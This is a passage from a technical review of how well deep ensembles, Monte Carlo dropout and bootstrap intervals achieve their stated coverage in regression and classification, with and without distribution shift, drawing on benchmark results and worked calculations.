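| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 67% | 80% | 95% | 0.55 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
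| Naval gas turbine | 80% | 92% | 94% | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Power plant output | 40% | 43% | 96% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.05 |
| Protein structure | 41% | 38% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| Red wine quality | 39% | 36% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3.16 |
| Yacht resistance | 92% | 39% | 94% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 2.36 |
| Mean | 63% | 60% | 94% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 2.23 |

Neither neural method reached 95% coverage on any dataset. On the power plant data, the ensemble's intervals were about a quarter as wide as linear regression's. If linear regression's errors were normal, shrinking its intervals to that width would cut their coverage from 96% to about 38%, close to the ensemble's 40%. The ensemble's low coverage on these data was therefore mainly due to its narrow intervals, and poor predictions need not have contributed.

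By a rough calculation that assumes normal errors and intervals of constant width, disagreement between the networks made up only about 7% of the variance of the errors. The half-width of 0.125 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.064 between networks. For such an interval to contain 40% of outcomes, the errors must have had a standard deviation of about 0.24. The remaining 93% of the variance was noise and any error that all 40 networks shared.

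The differences between datasets also suggest that the ensemble's coverage is low because its intervals leave out noise in the outcomes. Coverage was highest on the yacht, energy and naval data, where it averaged 86%, compared with 51% on the other six datasets. The energy and naval data come from simulators and the yacht data from towing-tank tests, so their outcomes probably contain little noise, and leaving it out should reduce coverage only slightly.

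Dropout's 39% coverage on the yacht data needs another explanation, because its intervals were wider on average than the ensemble's, which contained 92% of outcomes. Either dropout's predictions were less accurate, or its intervals were wide for the wrong yachts. The second is plausible because dropout's spread tends to grow with the size of the prediction, and a hull's resistance rises steeply with speed. The intervals could have been wider than needed for fast yachts and far too narrow for slow ones.

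The shortfall did not affect every kind of neural network. Kompa and colleagues also fitted Bayesian networks by variational inference and calculated the intervals from an estimated variance. These intervals averaged 96% coverage, and their width on the power plant data was 1.00.

### What changes when the interval includes noise

Lawal and colleagues gave each network a second output for the noise variance and added that variance to the disagreement between predictions. On test data from the same distribution as the training data, coverage averaged 96% over seven engineering datasets for both the deep ensemble and dropout, and was at least 92% on each dataset. Five of the datasets (concrete, energy, power plant, yacht and naval) also appear in the table above. On those five, the intervals of Kompa and colleagues averaged 71% coverage for the ensemble and 65% for dropout.

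Sluijterman and colleagues calculated both kinds of interval from the same deep ensembles. On simulated concrete data, the 80% confidence intervals, which leave out noise, averaged 6.4 MPa wide, while the 80% prediction intervals averaged 21.1 MPa. If the prediction intervals were correct and the errors normal, the confidence intervals would contain only about 30% of new outcomes. Leaving out the noise term could therefore explain the whole gap on data this noisy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had seen a similar gap in their experiment on song release years.

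The two studies differed in other ways, so the noise term's exact share is unknown. Lawal and colleagues used five networks instead of 40 and 100 dropout passes instead of 200, set interval ends at 1.96 standard deviations instead of at quantiles, and trained on at most 3,000 cases. Their unshifted test data came only from the source range, such as concrete up to 28 days old or the coolest three-quarters of the power plant's hours, whereas Kompa and colleagues split the full datasets.

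The criterion for choosing settings differed too. Kompa and colleagues picked the settings with the smallest typical prediction error, a criterion that ignores interval width, and they acknowledge that such choices strongly affect uncertainty estimates. Lawal and colleagues used the Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + 40\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, or zero if it falls inside. Lower is better. An interval 10 MPa wide scores 10 if it contains the outcome and 50 if it misses by 1 MPa, so the score penalises narrow intervals that often miss as well as needlessly wide ones.

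This tuning was probably not the main reason for the 96%. Lawal and colleagues also ran every method with default settings. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that tuning did not significantly improve the Winkler score of either the deep ensemble or dropout on unshifted data.

However, a noise estimate does not guarantee the right coverage. In the same benchmark, a boosted-tree model that predicted the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles directly averaged 81% coverage and did not reach 90% on any dataset. NGBoost, which uses boosted trees to predict a mean and a noise variance, averaged 88%. The conformal methods, which have a coverage guarantee for this setting, contained at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. A test of the Winkler scores found no systematic difference between the methods, although with only seven datasets it could have missed a moderate one.

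The guarantee holds only if the held-out cases are like the new ones. One of the seven datasets records turbofan engines cycle by cycle, and the task is to predict how long each engine will last. When Lawal and colleagues set the width of conformal intervals from randomly chosen rows, the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines. Its errors on the held-out rows were therefore too small, so the intervals were too narrow. For the simplest conformal method, coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and in the worst band of remaining life from 90% to 78%. Holding out whole engines avoided the problem. A concrete producer with several cylinders from each batch should likewise keep each batch together when splitting the data.

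### Coverage at each input

All these figures are for marginal coverage. Sluijterman and colleagues checked coverage at individual inputs using their random-forest simulations, in which they knew the true average for every input. They simulated 100 datasets, trained new networks on each, and calculated 80% intervals for the same test inputs.

For each input $x$, let $c(x)$ be the share of the 100 confidence intervals that contained the true average $f(x)$. Their score, which they call a Brier score, is the average squared distance from the target:

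$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c(x_i) - 0.80\big)^2 .$$

In this score, too much coverage at some inputs does not offset too little at others. Its square root gives a typical deviation in coverage. Even correct intervals would score about 0.0016, a deviation of 4 percentage points, because coverage measured over 100 datasets varies by chance.

For prediction intervals, Sluijterman and colleagues used the same score but calculated the probability that a new outcome would fall inside the interval. They did not test prediction intervals from the naive bootstrap, and they used the version of dropout that learns its dropout rate. The results for the simulated concrete data are below.

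| Method | Squared coverage error, confidence interval | Typical deviation | Width (MPa) | Squared coverage error, prediction interval | Typical deviation | Width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped deep ensemble | 0.026 | 16 points | 8.7 | 0.008 | 9 points | 22.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.082 | 29 points | 6.4 | 0.015 | 12 points | 21.1 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 39 points | 6.0 | 0.026 | 16 points | 20.1 |
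| Naive bootstrap | 0.33 | 57 points | 7.9 | – | – | – |

Sluijterman and colleagues describe the deep ensemble's confidence intervals as generally too narrow and dropout's as often far too narrow. The bootstrapped deep ensemble, which adds the variance due to finite data, had confidence intervals about a third wider and did better. It beat the ordinary deep ensemble on confidence intervals in seven of eight simulations, each based on a different dataset, and on prediction intervals in six. Dropout's confidence intervals were as good as or better than the bootstrapped deep ensemble's in three simulations and far worse in the other five.

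Prediction intervals came much closer to their target coverage than confidence intervals did, because noise made up most of their width. The difference was clearest on the simulated power plant data, where the deep ensemble's prediction intervals were typically off by under 3 percentage points and its confidence intervals by about 35. For dropout, the figures were about 5 and 60. A developer who checked only the prediction intervals would have seen little sign that the estimates of model variance were poor.

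The size of the bootstrapped ensemble's advantage depends on the simulation. When Sluijterman and colleagues used a neural network instead of a random forest as the true function, both ensembles did well on the concrete data. The squared coverage errors of their 90% confidence intervals were 0.024 with the correction and 0.033 without it. The task was easier because the networks were learning a function of their own kind. Real concrete data may not resemble either simulation, so the ranking of the two methods is better supported than the size of the gap between them.

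Normal noise was another favourable assumption. In a test with strongly skewed noise, the prediction intervals did not reach their stated coverage, because 1.28 standard deviations on each side do not contain 80% of a skewed distribution.

### Does the bootstrap do better?

On the simulated concrete data, the naive bootstrap's confidence intervals were wider than the deep ensemble's and had four times the squared coverage error, even though the bootstrap includes both the finite-data and the optimisation variance. Sluijterman and colleagues found that its coverage varied widely from input to input. On the simulated robot-arm data, its squared error was 0.62. At a stated coverage of 80%, intervals that never contain the truth would score 0.64, so the bootstrap's average coverage was at most about 4%.

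The likely cause is systematic error, which the spread of the resampled networks' predictions does not measure. Training on fewer distinct cases probably added to this error, since the typical error on the concrete simulation rose from 10.4 to 12.5 MPa. More resamples would locate the ends of the interval more precisely but would not move its centre closer to the truth.

Fewer distinct cases may not fully explain the bootstrap's weakness, though. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of unique data points and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. They questioned the role of random data as a source of uncertainty in deep learning. Their experiments used small ensembles on problems with little noise, where resampling helps less.

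In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) separately measured how much uncertainty in neural network classifiers comes from the training data and how much comes from randomness in training. They created many reweighted versions of the training data and trained an ensemble on each. Differences between the ensembles' average predictions showed the effect of the data, while differences within an ensemble showed the effect of random training. They measured both as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the correct model would reduce uncertainty about the label. Most of the total came from random training, which an ordinary deep ensemble already includes.

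This seems to conflict with the protein simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues, in which the finite-data variance was the larger part with fewer than 5,000 training cases. The tasks and measures differ, and the balance between the two sources may differ too. The balance also depends on whether the prediction comes from one network or an average of several, because averaging reduces only the optimisation variance. On the simulated concrete data, the finite-data part is just under half of the variance of a single network but 82% of the variance of the five-network average. Random training can therefore cause most of the disagreement between networks even when limited data cause most of the error in their combined prediction. Neither Nixon and colleagues nor Jain and Bates give a reason to expect a deep ensemble's confidence intervals to have correct coverage on a small regression dataset.

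If systematic error is the main obstacle, more elaborate resampling will not remove it, but separate data might. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with $w_i f_i$ Ensembles*, tested this on a problem from particle physics. A detector records a mixture of two kinds of particle jet, and the aim is to estimate the share of each kind. This requires the ratio of two probability densities, $r(x)$, which says how much more likely an observation $x$ is under one kind than under the other. They trained $M$ networks $f_i$ on bootstrap resamples and combined them as

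$$\log \hat r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat w_i f_i(x),$$

with the weights $\hat w_i$ fitted on separate data. Intervals for the share then included the uncertainty in those weights.

For comparison, they averaged the same kind of networks with equal weights. The resulting intervals contained the true share less often than stated, and in the jet problem the estimates had a clear bias whose size and direction changed from one training run to the next. With fitted weights, coverage came close to nominal at 16 networks in a simple problem with two normal distributions and at 32 in the jet problem. With fewer networks, the intervals were generally too narrow, probably because no weighted combination could match the true ratio.

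The comparison does not directly test ordinary bootstrap intervals. The equal-weight version treated the estimated ratio as exact, so its intervals excluded the networks' error. In the successful version, the width came from uncertainty about the weights, and the bootstrap served only to produce varied networks. Still, the results support the view that coverage depends on correcting the networks' shared error as well as measuring their spread.

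Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, offer a bootstrap with a coverage guarantee for the true average. It divides the data into four parts:

1. The first part trains a network to predict the mean.
2. The second trains another network to predict the noise variance from the first network's squared errors.
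3. The third supplies inputs for a bootstrap. The method simulates new outcomes by adding randomly drawn, rescaled errors to the predicted means, then trains a network on each simulated dataset.
4. The fourth compares the bootstrapped networks with real outcomes they have not seen.

The last step accounts for the systematic error. On new data, a network's average squared error is the noise variance plus the average squared distance between its prediction and the true mean. Subtracting the estimated noise variance therefore leaves the model's own error, including any part that all the networks share. Madrid Padilla and colleagues report that their intervals consistently reached the desired coverage at a reasonable length, both in simulations and on real data.

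The guarantee holds on average over inputs, under assumptions that include bounded outcomes. The method uses the same half-width for every input, as the simplest conformal intervals do, so width cannot be used to decide which mixes should go to the engineer.

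## How much coverage is lost when the data shift?

The average loss of coverage ranges from about 1 to 48 percentage points in the studies that measured it. The loss depends mainly on how far the new data lie from the training data, and less on whether the intervals come from a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Kompa and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on distorted images. Gustafsson and colleagues (2023) tested models that estimate quantities from images, often taken in new places or conditions. Lawal and colleagues (October 2026) tested engineering models on conditions increasingly unlike those in the training data. All three included deep ensembles and two included dropout, but none included the bootstrap.

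### Distorted images

Kompa and colleagues tested only their classifiers under shift, not their regression models. They used existing predictions from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, who had trained networks on clean images and then run them on distorted ones. The images came from three public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The distortions were of three kinds:

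- Rotation turned the digits by 15 to 180 degrees, in steps of 15.
- Translation moved the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs sideways, and whatever left the image at one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.
- Corruption degraded the photographs in 16 ways, such as noise and blur, at five intensities each.

Kompa and colleagues formed a 95% prediction set of labels for each image and checked whether it contained the correct label. Unlike the study's regression intervals, these sets account for noise, because a classifier's probabilities can reflect an image's ambiguity. The table gives averages over all levels of each distortion, ordered from the smallest loss of coverage to the largest. Each arrow points from the value for clean images to the value for distorted ones.

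| Images and distortion | Ensemble coverage | Labels per set | Dropout coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, translated | 99.2% → 98.1% | 1.5 → 1.9 | 98.8% → 97.0% | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 97.0% → 92.3% | 13 → 105 | 96.1% → 85.8% | 13 → 88 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 99.2% → 91.1% | 1.5 → 2.4 | 98.7% → 88.6% | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| MNIST, translated | 99.8% → 54.2% | 1.0 → 2.3 | 99.9% → 53.3% | 1.1 → 2.4 |
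| MNIST, rotated | 99.8% → 51.6% | 1.0 → 2.1 | 99.9% → 55.2% | 1.1 → 2.3 |

On clean images, the 95% sets contained the correct label up to 99.9% of the time. A set has to hold at least one label, so if a network's first choice is right for 99% of images, its sets have at least 99% coverage, whatever level the developer asked for. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's coverage fell by 8 points, but because it started above the stated 95%, it ended only 4 points below it. Intervals for a numerical quantity don't have this built-in excess coverage.

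On ImageNet, the ensemble kept most of its coverage by returning far larger sets. A random set of 105 of the 1,000 labels would contain the right one only about 10% of the time, so the ensemble still did much better than chance. But a list of 105 labels is little use to someone who needs to know what is in the picture. On the rotated digits, the sets grew only from one label to about two, and coverage fell by almost half.

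A comparison with ordinary single networks shows how much the ensemble and dropout helped. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, coverage was 82% for a single network and 91% for the ensemble, which halved the share of misses. On corrupted ImageNet images, the single network reached 85%, dropout 86% and the ensemble 92%. On rotated digits, the single network reached 47%, only a few points less than the ensemble or dropout. A Bayesian network fitted by variational inference had the highest coverage on rotated digits, 71%, but its sets contained almost five of the ten digits on average.

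The averages include both slight and extreme distortions. When the digits were rotated by 15 degrees, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. Coverage fell at larger angles, then partly recovered beyond about 120 degrees because digits such as 0 and 8 look the same upside down. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kompa and colleagues had 80 results per method at each intensity, from five trained versions and 16 corruptions. Up to the third of the five intensities, at least half of the results for the ensemble and for dropout were at or above 95%, so most of the loss came from the stronger corruptions.

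Corruption is close to a pure covariate shift, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Rotation also changes the relation between image and label, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. This probably explains only a small part of the coverage lost on rotated digits, since few digits look like another digit when rotated, and translation, which creates no such confusion, reduced coverage about as much.

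### Quantities estimated from images

Gustafsson and colleagues trained networks to estimate a number from a small image, such as how many cells it shows. Their "Gaussian ensemble" is the deep ensemble described earlier, with five networks. Before any test, they corrected the intervals on validation images from the same source as the training images. They added the same amount $q$ to both ends of every interval,

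$$[\,l(x) - q,\ u(x) + q\,],$$

and chose $q$ so that exactly 90% of the validation outcomes fell inside. If the original intervals were too wide, $q$ was negative. This step removes errors of scale that were already present on the source data, so a clear shortfall on the test images is mostly due to the shift. In two synthetic tasks without a shift, counting cells and estimating the angle of a chair, the deep ensemble's coverage was 90% and 91%.

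Gustafsson and colleagues created a shift by restricting the outcomes in the training and validation images but testing on the full range. The model had to extrapolate beyond the outcomes in its training data in the "tails" versions, and interpolate across a missing middle part of the range in the "gap" versions. They also widened the test range for cell counts in steps, from slightly beyond the training range to the full 1 to 200 cells, and coverage fell further as the range grew.

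| Task | Outcomes in training | Outcomes in testing | Deep ensemble coverage | Estimated coverage outside the training outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair angle, gap | 0–30° and 60–90° | 0–90° | 73% | 39% |
| Cell count, gap | 1–49 and 151–200 | 1–200 | 71% | 52% |
| Chair angle, tails | 15–75° | 0–90° | 62% | 5% |
| Cell count, tails | 51–150 | 1–200 | 59% | 27% |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a result that Gustafsson and colleagues report. It assumes that the test outcomes are evenly spread over their range. In the cell-count "tails" task, half of the test images then have counts within the training range. These resemble the validation images, so about 90% of them should fall inside their intervals. If $c$ is the coverage for the other half,

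$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5\,c = 0.587,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.27$. The average of 59% therefore combines images on which the intervals work as intended with images on which they mostly fail. If every test image had a count outside the training range, coverage would be closer to 27%. For chairs turned further than any in the training images, the intervals contained almost none of the true angles.

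These shifts select images by their outcomes, whereas a covariate shift would select them by their inputs. The difference hardly matters for the synthetic chairs, because the image determines the angle almost exactly. It matters more when the image leaves the outcome uncertain, as in a medical dataset where the task is to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from an ultrasound image. The training images show the heart at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and the test images show it just before a contraction, when the volume is large. A blurred image might be compatible with both 50 ml and 80 ml, in which case 50 ml is more likely in the training data and 80 ml is more likely in the test data. The same image then has a different average outcome in the test data, so the shift is partly conditional.

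Gustafsson and colleagues also tested six real-world datasets, including this one. The table compares the deep ensemble's coverage with that of a single network of the same kind. The researchers did not repeat the wealth test with 95% intervals.

| Quantity to estimate | Shift | Deep ensemble, 90% intervals | Single network, 90% intervals | Deep ensemble, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour area | Other scans from the same collection | 87% | 87% | 91% |
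| Wealth, from satellite images | Other African countries | 87% | 84% | – |
| Skin lesion area | From Austria to Australia | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| Building area, from the air | From two American cities to rural Austria | 81% | 70% | 89% |
| Left ventricular volume | From contracted to filled hearts | 80% | 73% | 88% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Tissue from other hospitals, prepared differently | 55% | 59% | 67% |

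None of the ten methods in the study produced 90% intervals that covered 90% of cases on any of the six datasets. On average, the deep ensemble covered 79% of cases and the single network 76%, so the ensemble missed about twice the stated 10%. On the five datasets with results for both 90% and 95% intervals, switching to 95% intervals raised the deep ensemble's average coverage from 77% to 84%, still short of 95%.

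The small shortfall on brain tumours may not be due to a shift. The benchmark's 484 brain scans were split at random, and each scan supplied dozens of similar images. The 6,252 test images therefore come from only about a hundred scans, and a few unusual patients could account for a three-point difference. The other datasets involve real shifts, but it is hard to say which kind. Satellite images of another country look different, which is a covariate shift, but a tin roof may also indicate a different level of wealth there, which is a conditional shift.

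The severity of a shift is also hard to judge in advance. Gustafsson and colleagues replaced the images of rural Austria with images of Vienna or Kitsap County, Washington, which they thought might be more like the training images of Austin and Chicago, but coverage showed no clear trend.

On the cell nuclei, an ensemble whose members predicted only the mean had 81% coverage, against 55% for the ensemble that also predicted the noise variance. This contrasts with the earlier finding that, without a shift, intervals that leave out the noise variance are far too narrow. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the result. The simpler ensemble probably did not suffer from the missing term because the correction on validation images extends both ends of each interval by $q$, which supplies a constant allowance for noise. The noise variance the other ensemble learned may have been wrong for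 tissue with unfamiliar staining.

### From overlapping data to extrapolation

Lawal and colleagues designed their benchmark to increase the shift in defined steps. For each of seven datasets they chose a shift variable, such as the age of the concrete, and compared three situations:

1. **No shift.** They divided the source data at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. **Mild shift.** They assigned each case to the source data with probability $1/(1 + e^{1.5z})$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its shift variable exceeds the average. All remaining cases formed the target data.
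3. **Severe shift.** They put every case up to a threshold in the source data and every case above it in the target data.

Under the mild shift, a case with an average value has a 50% chance of entering the source data. The chance is 18% for a case one standard deviation above average and 82% for a case one standard deviation below. The target data therefore lean towards high values. The source data still contain some high values under the mild shift, but none under the severe shift.

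| Dataset | Source data under the severe shift | Target data under the severe shift | Type of severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | Extrapolation |
| Heating needs of buildings | Glazing area up to 25% | Glazing area of 40% | Extrapolation |
| Power plant output | Coolest three-quarters of hours | Hottest quarter | Extrapolation |
| Yacht resistance | Lower speeds for the hull's length | Higher speeds | Extrapolation |
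| Wear of a naval gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | Extrapolation |
| Remaining life of jet engines | Compressor faults only | Compressor and fan faults | Conditional |
| Carbon monoxide in a street | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 | Conditional |

In the first five datasets, the shift variable is one of the model's inputs. Selecting cases by an input does not change how the outcome depends on the inputs, so both the mild and the severe shifts are pure covariate shifts. In the last two datasets, the selection depends on the type of fault or the date, neither of which the model receives as an input. The relation between inputs and outcome can therefore change even under the mild shift. With the jet engines, for example, the mild shift puts a fifth of the second group's engines into the source data, so the new fault is rare in training but not absent.

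Averaged over the seven datasets and five repeated runs of each, the 95% intervals had the following coverage:

| Situation | Deep ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 96% | 96% |
| Mild shift, all cases | 91% | 93% |
| Mild shift, worst group | 81% | 85% |
| Severe shift | 60% | 65% |

For the deep ensemble, misses rose from 4% of cases to 9% and then to 40%. Under the mild shift, the misses were concentrated in particular groups, so coverage in those groups fell further than the average suggests. For concrete, yachts and the naval turbine, the groups are bands of the shift variable, and the worst group was the one furthest from the source data (for concrete, the oldest specimens). Chance slightly exaggerates the gap between the worst group and the average, because the lowest of several measured coverages tends to fall below its true value and groups could have as few as 15 test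 cases.

Lawal and colleagues tested whether each method lost coverage consistently. They paired each model's coverage on shifted data with its coverage on unshifted data, which gave 35 pairs per method, and used a stricter significance threshold because they ran 24 such tests. Under the mild shift, only three of the 12 methods had a significant loss, and neither the deep ensemble nor dropout was among them. A method could lose coverage without a significant result, because the test depends on how consistently a loss recurs as well as on its size. The deep ensemble lost about as much as one of the three, a conformal method whose coverage fell only from 95% to 91%.

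Under the severe shift, the deep ensemble and dropout both had statistically significant losses in coverage. But the 35 pairs come from only seven datasets, so the test shows that the loss recurs on these datasets, not how common it is elsewhere.

It is unclear whether dropout is better than the deep ensemble under a severe shift. Dropout had higher coverage despite narrower intervals (31% of the full range of outcomes, against 41% for the ensemble) because its predictions were more accurate. But a test on the Winkler score, which combines width with misses, showed no systematic difference among the 11 methods that always return an interval. The ensemble also did better than dropout on the corrupted photographs, so neither method is consistently better.

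The type of severe shift mattered more than the choice of method. Across those 11 methods, which include tree-based and conformal ones, coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two conditional shifts. Every method, including the deep ensemble and dropout, was further from 95% under extrapolation. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 46% average should not be read as a typical value.

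Only two datasets had a conditional shift, so these results do not show that conditional shifts are generally milder. A conditional shift can be large if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes a lot. If a new slag supplier halved the strength of every mix, a model's intervals could miss almost every outcome even though all the inputs were familiar.

In the air-quality data, coverage fell as soon as winter began. Lawal and colleagues followed one run of the deep ensemble month by month after the switch on 1 December. Coverage was at least 93% on held-out hours from before that date, but stayed between 77% and 84% from December to March. Tests on the earlier months would therefore have given no warning of the loss.

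Other work also finds small losses near the training data and larger ones further away. A model with many inputs rarely has a sharp limit to its training range, so *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) scored each test case by how much extrapolation it required. For forests and neural networks that predict quantiles directly, coverage changed little at low scores, but the standard intervals began to contain too few outcomes at higher ones.

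In chemistry, *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts how drug compounds affect gene activity. The test compounds had core structures, or scaffolds, that were absent from the training data. This is close to a pure covariate shift, because the compounds are new but the biology is the same. If errors are normally distributed, ranges of one and two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain 68% and 95% of outcomes. Across 42 million compound-gene pairs, the ensemble's ranges contained 60% and 89%.

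A single correction factor raised these figures to 68% and 94%. The factor came from two groups of compounds with unseen scaffolds, and the test used a third group. It was therefore based on errors made under the same kind of shift, which a developer with only source data could not measure.

### Does the bootstrap keep its coverage?

There is little evidence on the bootstrap under shift, and most of it is indirect. A direct test would measure the share of outcomes that fall inside a neural network's bootstrap prediction intervals before and after a known shift. The closest studies come from materials science, chemistry and causal modelling, and each includes only part of such a test.

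Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, examined the standard deviation of bootstrapped predictions, mainly for properties of materials. The raw figure was too large for random forests and too small for Gaussian process models. They therefore rescaled it to

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{cal}}(x) = a\,\hat\sigma_{\text{boot}}(x) + b,$$

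with $a$ and $b$ fitted to errors on held-out cases. After this step, the standard deviations matched the actual errors well on data like the training data, including in one test with 25 neural networks. For substantially different data, Palmer and colleagues warn that the rescaled figure will probably understate the error, "perhaps severely". This is a warning and not a measurement, since their own tests concern similar data.

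The residual bootstrap, a variant common in chemical measurement, simulates new outcomes by resampling the errors that a model made on past cases. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) uses it as a baseline and states that it assumes past errors are representative of future ones. If a shift makes the errors larger, this assumption fails, and the failure can't be detected from the resampled errors.

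A direct comparison of the methods under shift comes from Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. Kurniawan and colleagues had 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They trained networks on a random 90% of these and formed ensembles of 100 models in four ways:

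- by bootstrapping the training data
- by Monte Carlo dropout
- by starting from different random weights, as in a deep ensemble without the noise output
- by saving copies of one network at different points in its training.

They then used the models for calculations that require extrapolation, such as how a crystal's energy changes with its spacing and how its atoms vibrate. Outside the training data, the spread of the predictions often levelled off or shrank while the errors grew. If the error keeps growing while the interval stays the same width, the interval will eventually miss the true value, so the finding implies a loss of coverage. But comparing spread with error does not show how often bootstrap intervals would contain the true value.

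An uncertainty estimate can be larger for predictions with larger errors and still be too small for all of them when the model extrapolates, so coverage has to be measured separately. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), which studies a related method that repeatedly leaves out part of the data, makes this point in its discussion of earlier work on interatomic potentials.

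*FADO* (2026) reports the coverage of bootstrap intervals for a network that estimates which variables cause an outcome. The test used simulated systems that the network had not seen in training. Intervals with a stated coverage of 95% contained the correct value for 82% of variables in the easiest type of system and 39% in the hardest. These intervals are for the role of each variable, not for new outcomes. The new systems may also have come from the same distribution as the training systems, so the low coverage is not necessarily an effect of shift.

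The hardest systems were linear ones in which different causal explanations fit the data equally well. In these systems, coverage was only 25% for the variables that were causes. Resampling the data cannot show which explanation is right, so the resampled estimates can all be close to the same wrong answer. A bootstrapped network that extrapolates may have the same problem, because no resample contains a case from the region where it has to predict.

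## Why do the intervals not widen enough?

An interval widens after a shift only if the versions of the network disagree more or predict more noise. A shift can cause large errors without either change, because all the versions learned from the same source data and can go wrong in the same way.

### Errors that all the networks share

Averaging the members of an ensemble does not reduce an error that they all make, and their disagreement does not include it. To see what such an error does to coverage, measure everything in units of the noise's standard deviation. Let $b$ be the shared error and $h$ the interval's half-width. With normal noise, coverage is

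$$\Phi(h - b) - \Phi(-h - b),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Without a shared error, a half-width of 1.96 gives 95%. If all the networks overestimate strength by 2 and the interval stays the same, coverage falls to about 48%. The true average then lies just past the end of the interval, so about half of all outcomes miss it. Widening the interval by half raises coverage to about 83%. Getting back to 95% takes a half-width of 3.65, an increase of about 86%.

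Only a large disagreement widens an interval that much, because variances add and standard deviations do not. If the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of $m$, the total is $\sqrt{1 + m^2}$:

| Standard deviation between networks | Half-width | Widening | Coverage with a shared error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | none | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 12% | 58% |
| 1.12 | 2.94 | 50% | 83% |
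| 1.57 | 3.65 | 86% | 95% |

The disagreement need not match the shared error. If the shared error were 4 instead of 2, the widest interval in the table would contain only 36% of outcomes.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the shared error to finite data and to regularisation, the penalties and other restraints that stop a network from fitting noise. They simulated a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region where outcomes have almost no noise. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members agreed closely on the wrong curve but predicted too much noise, because each network learns the noise variance from its own errors. The learned variance is roughly

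$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big]^2 .$$

On source data, this overestimate of the noise can make up for leaving out model error. In a region without training cases, the network has no errors to learn from, so this compensation does not occur.

Jiménez and colleagues also compared the ensemble's disagreement with the variation among networks trained on 20 separate datasets, with 10 random starts for each. The ensemble's disagreement was smaller than this variation, as was the spread from every other method they tested, including the bootstrap. Jain and Bates report more favourable results, but their measure depends on differences between models, so it does not capture errors that the models share.

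### Straight lines beyond the training data

The networks in the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. Far enough from the data in any one direction, every unit stays either on or off, so the prediction becomes a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly this happens for very wide networks with two layers. In their experiments, predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. The networks extrapolated linear relations well if the training inputs covered every direction, but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

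As an invented example, suppose the average strength of a mix after $t$ days is $7 + 10\ln t$ MPa, and the oldest training specimens are 28 days old. At that age the average is 40.3 MPa and rises by 0.36 MPa a day. A network that has learned the curve perfectly up to 28 days, but extrapolates in a straight line from there, predicts 62.5 MPa at 90 days, when the true average is 52.0 MPa. Every member of an ensemble could make this same 10.5 MPa error, so their predictions would agree. With a noise standard deviation of 3 MPa, their interval of ±5.9 MPa would contain about 6% of outcomes.

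In practice, the slopes differ a little. If their standard deviation is 0.05 MPa a day, the standard deviation of the predictions is 3.1 MPa after another 62 days, which widens the interval to ±8.5 MPa, but it would still contain only about 25% of outcomes. Lawal and colleagues conclude that disagreement signals an unfamiliar input only when the members happen to extrapolate differently. Even then, the disagreement between straight lines grows in proportion to distance, whereas the shared error can grow faster. If the true relation is quadratic, the error grows with the square of the distance, so the interval is too narrow by a growing margin as the model extrapolates further.

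Intervals can widen even less in gaps inside the data than beyond its edge. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) explains that small differences in slope can make the networks' predictions diverge beyond the edge of the data, but in a gap the cases on both sides keep the predictions close together, so their spread hardly rises. A patient whose readings are each plausible, but whose combination of readings is new, could fall into such a gap.

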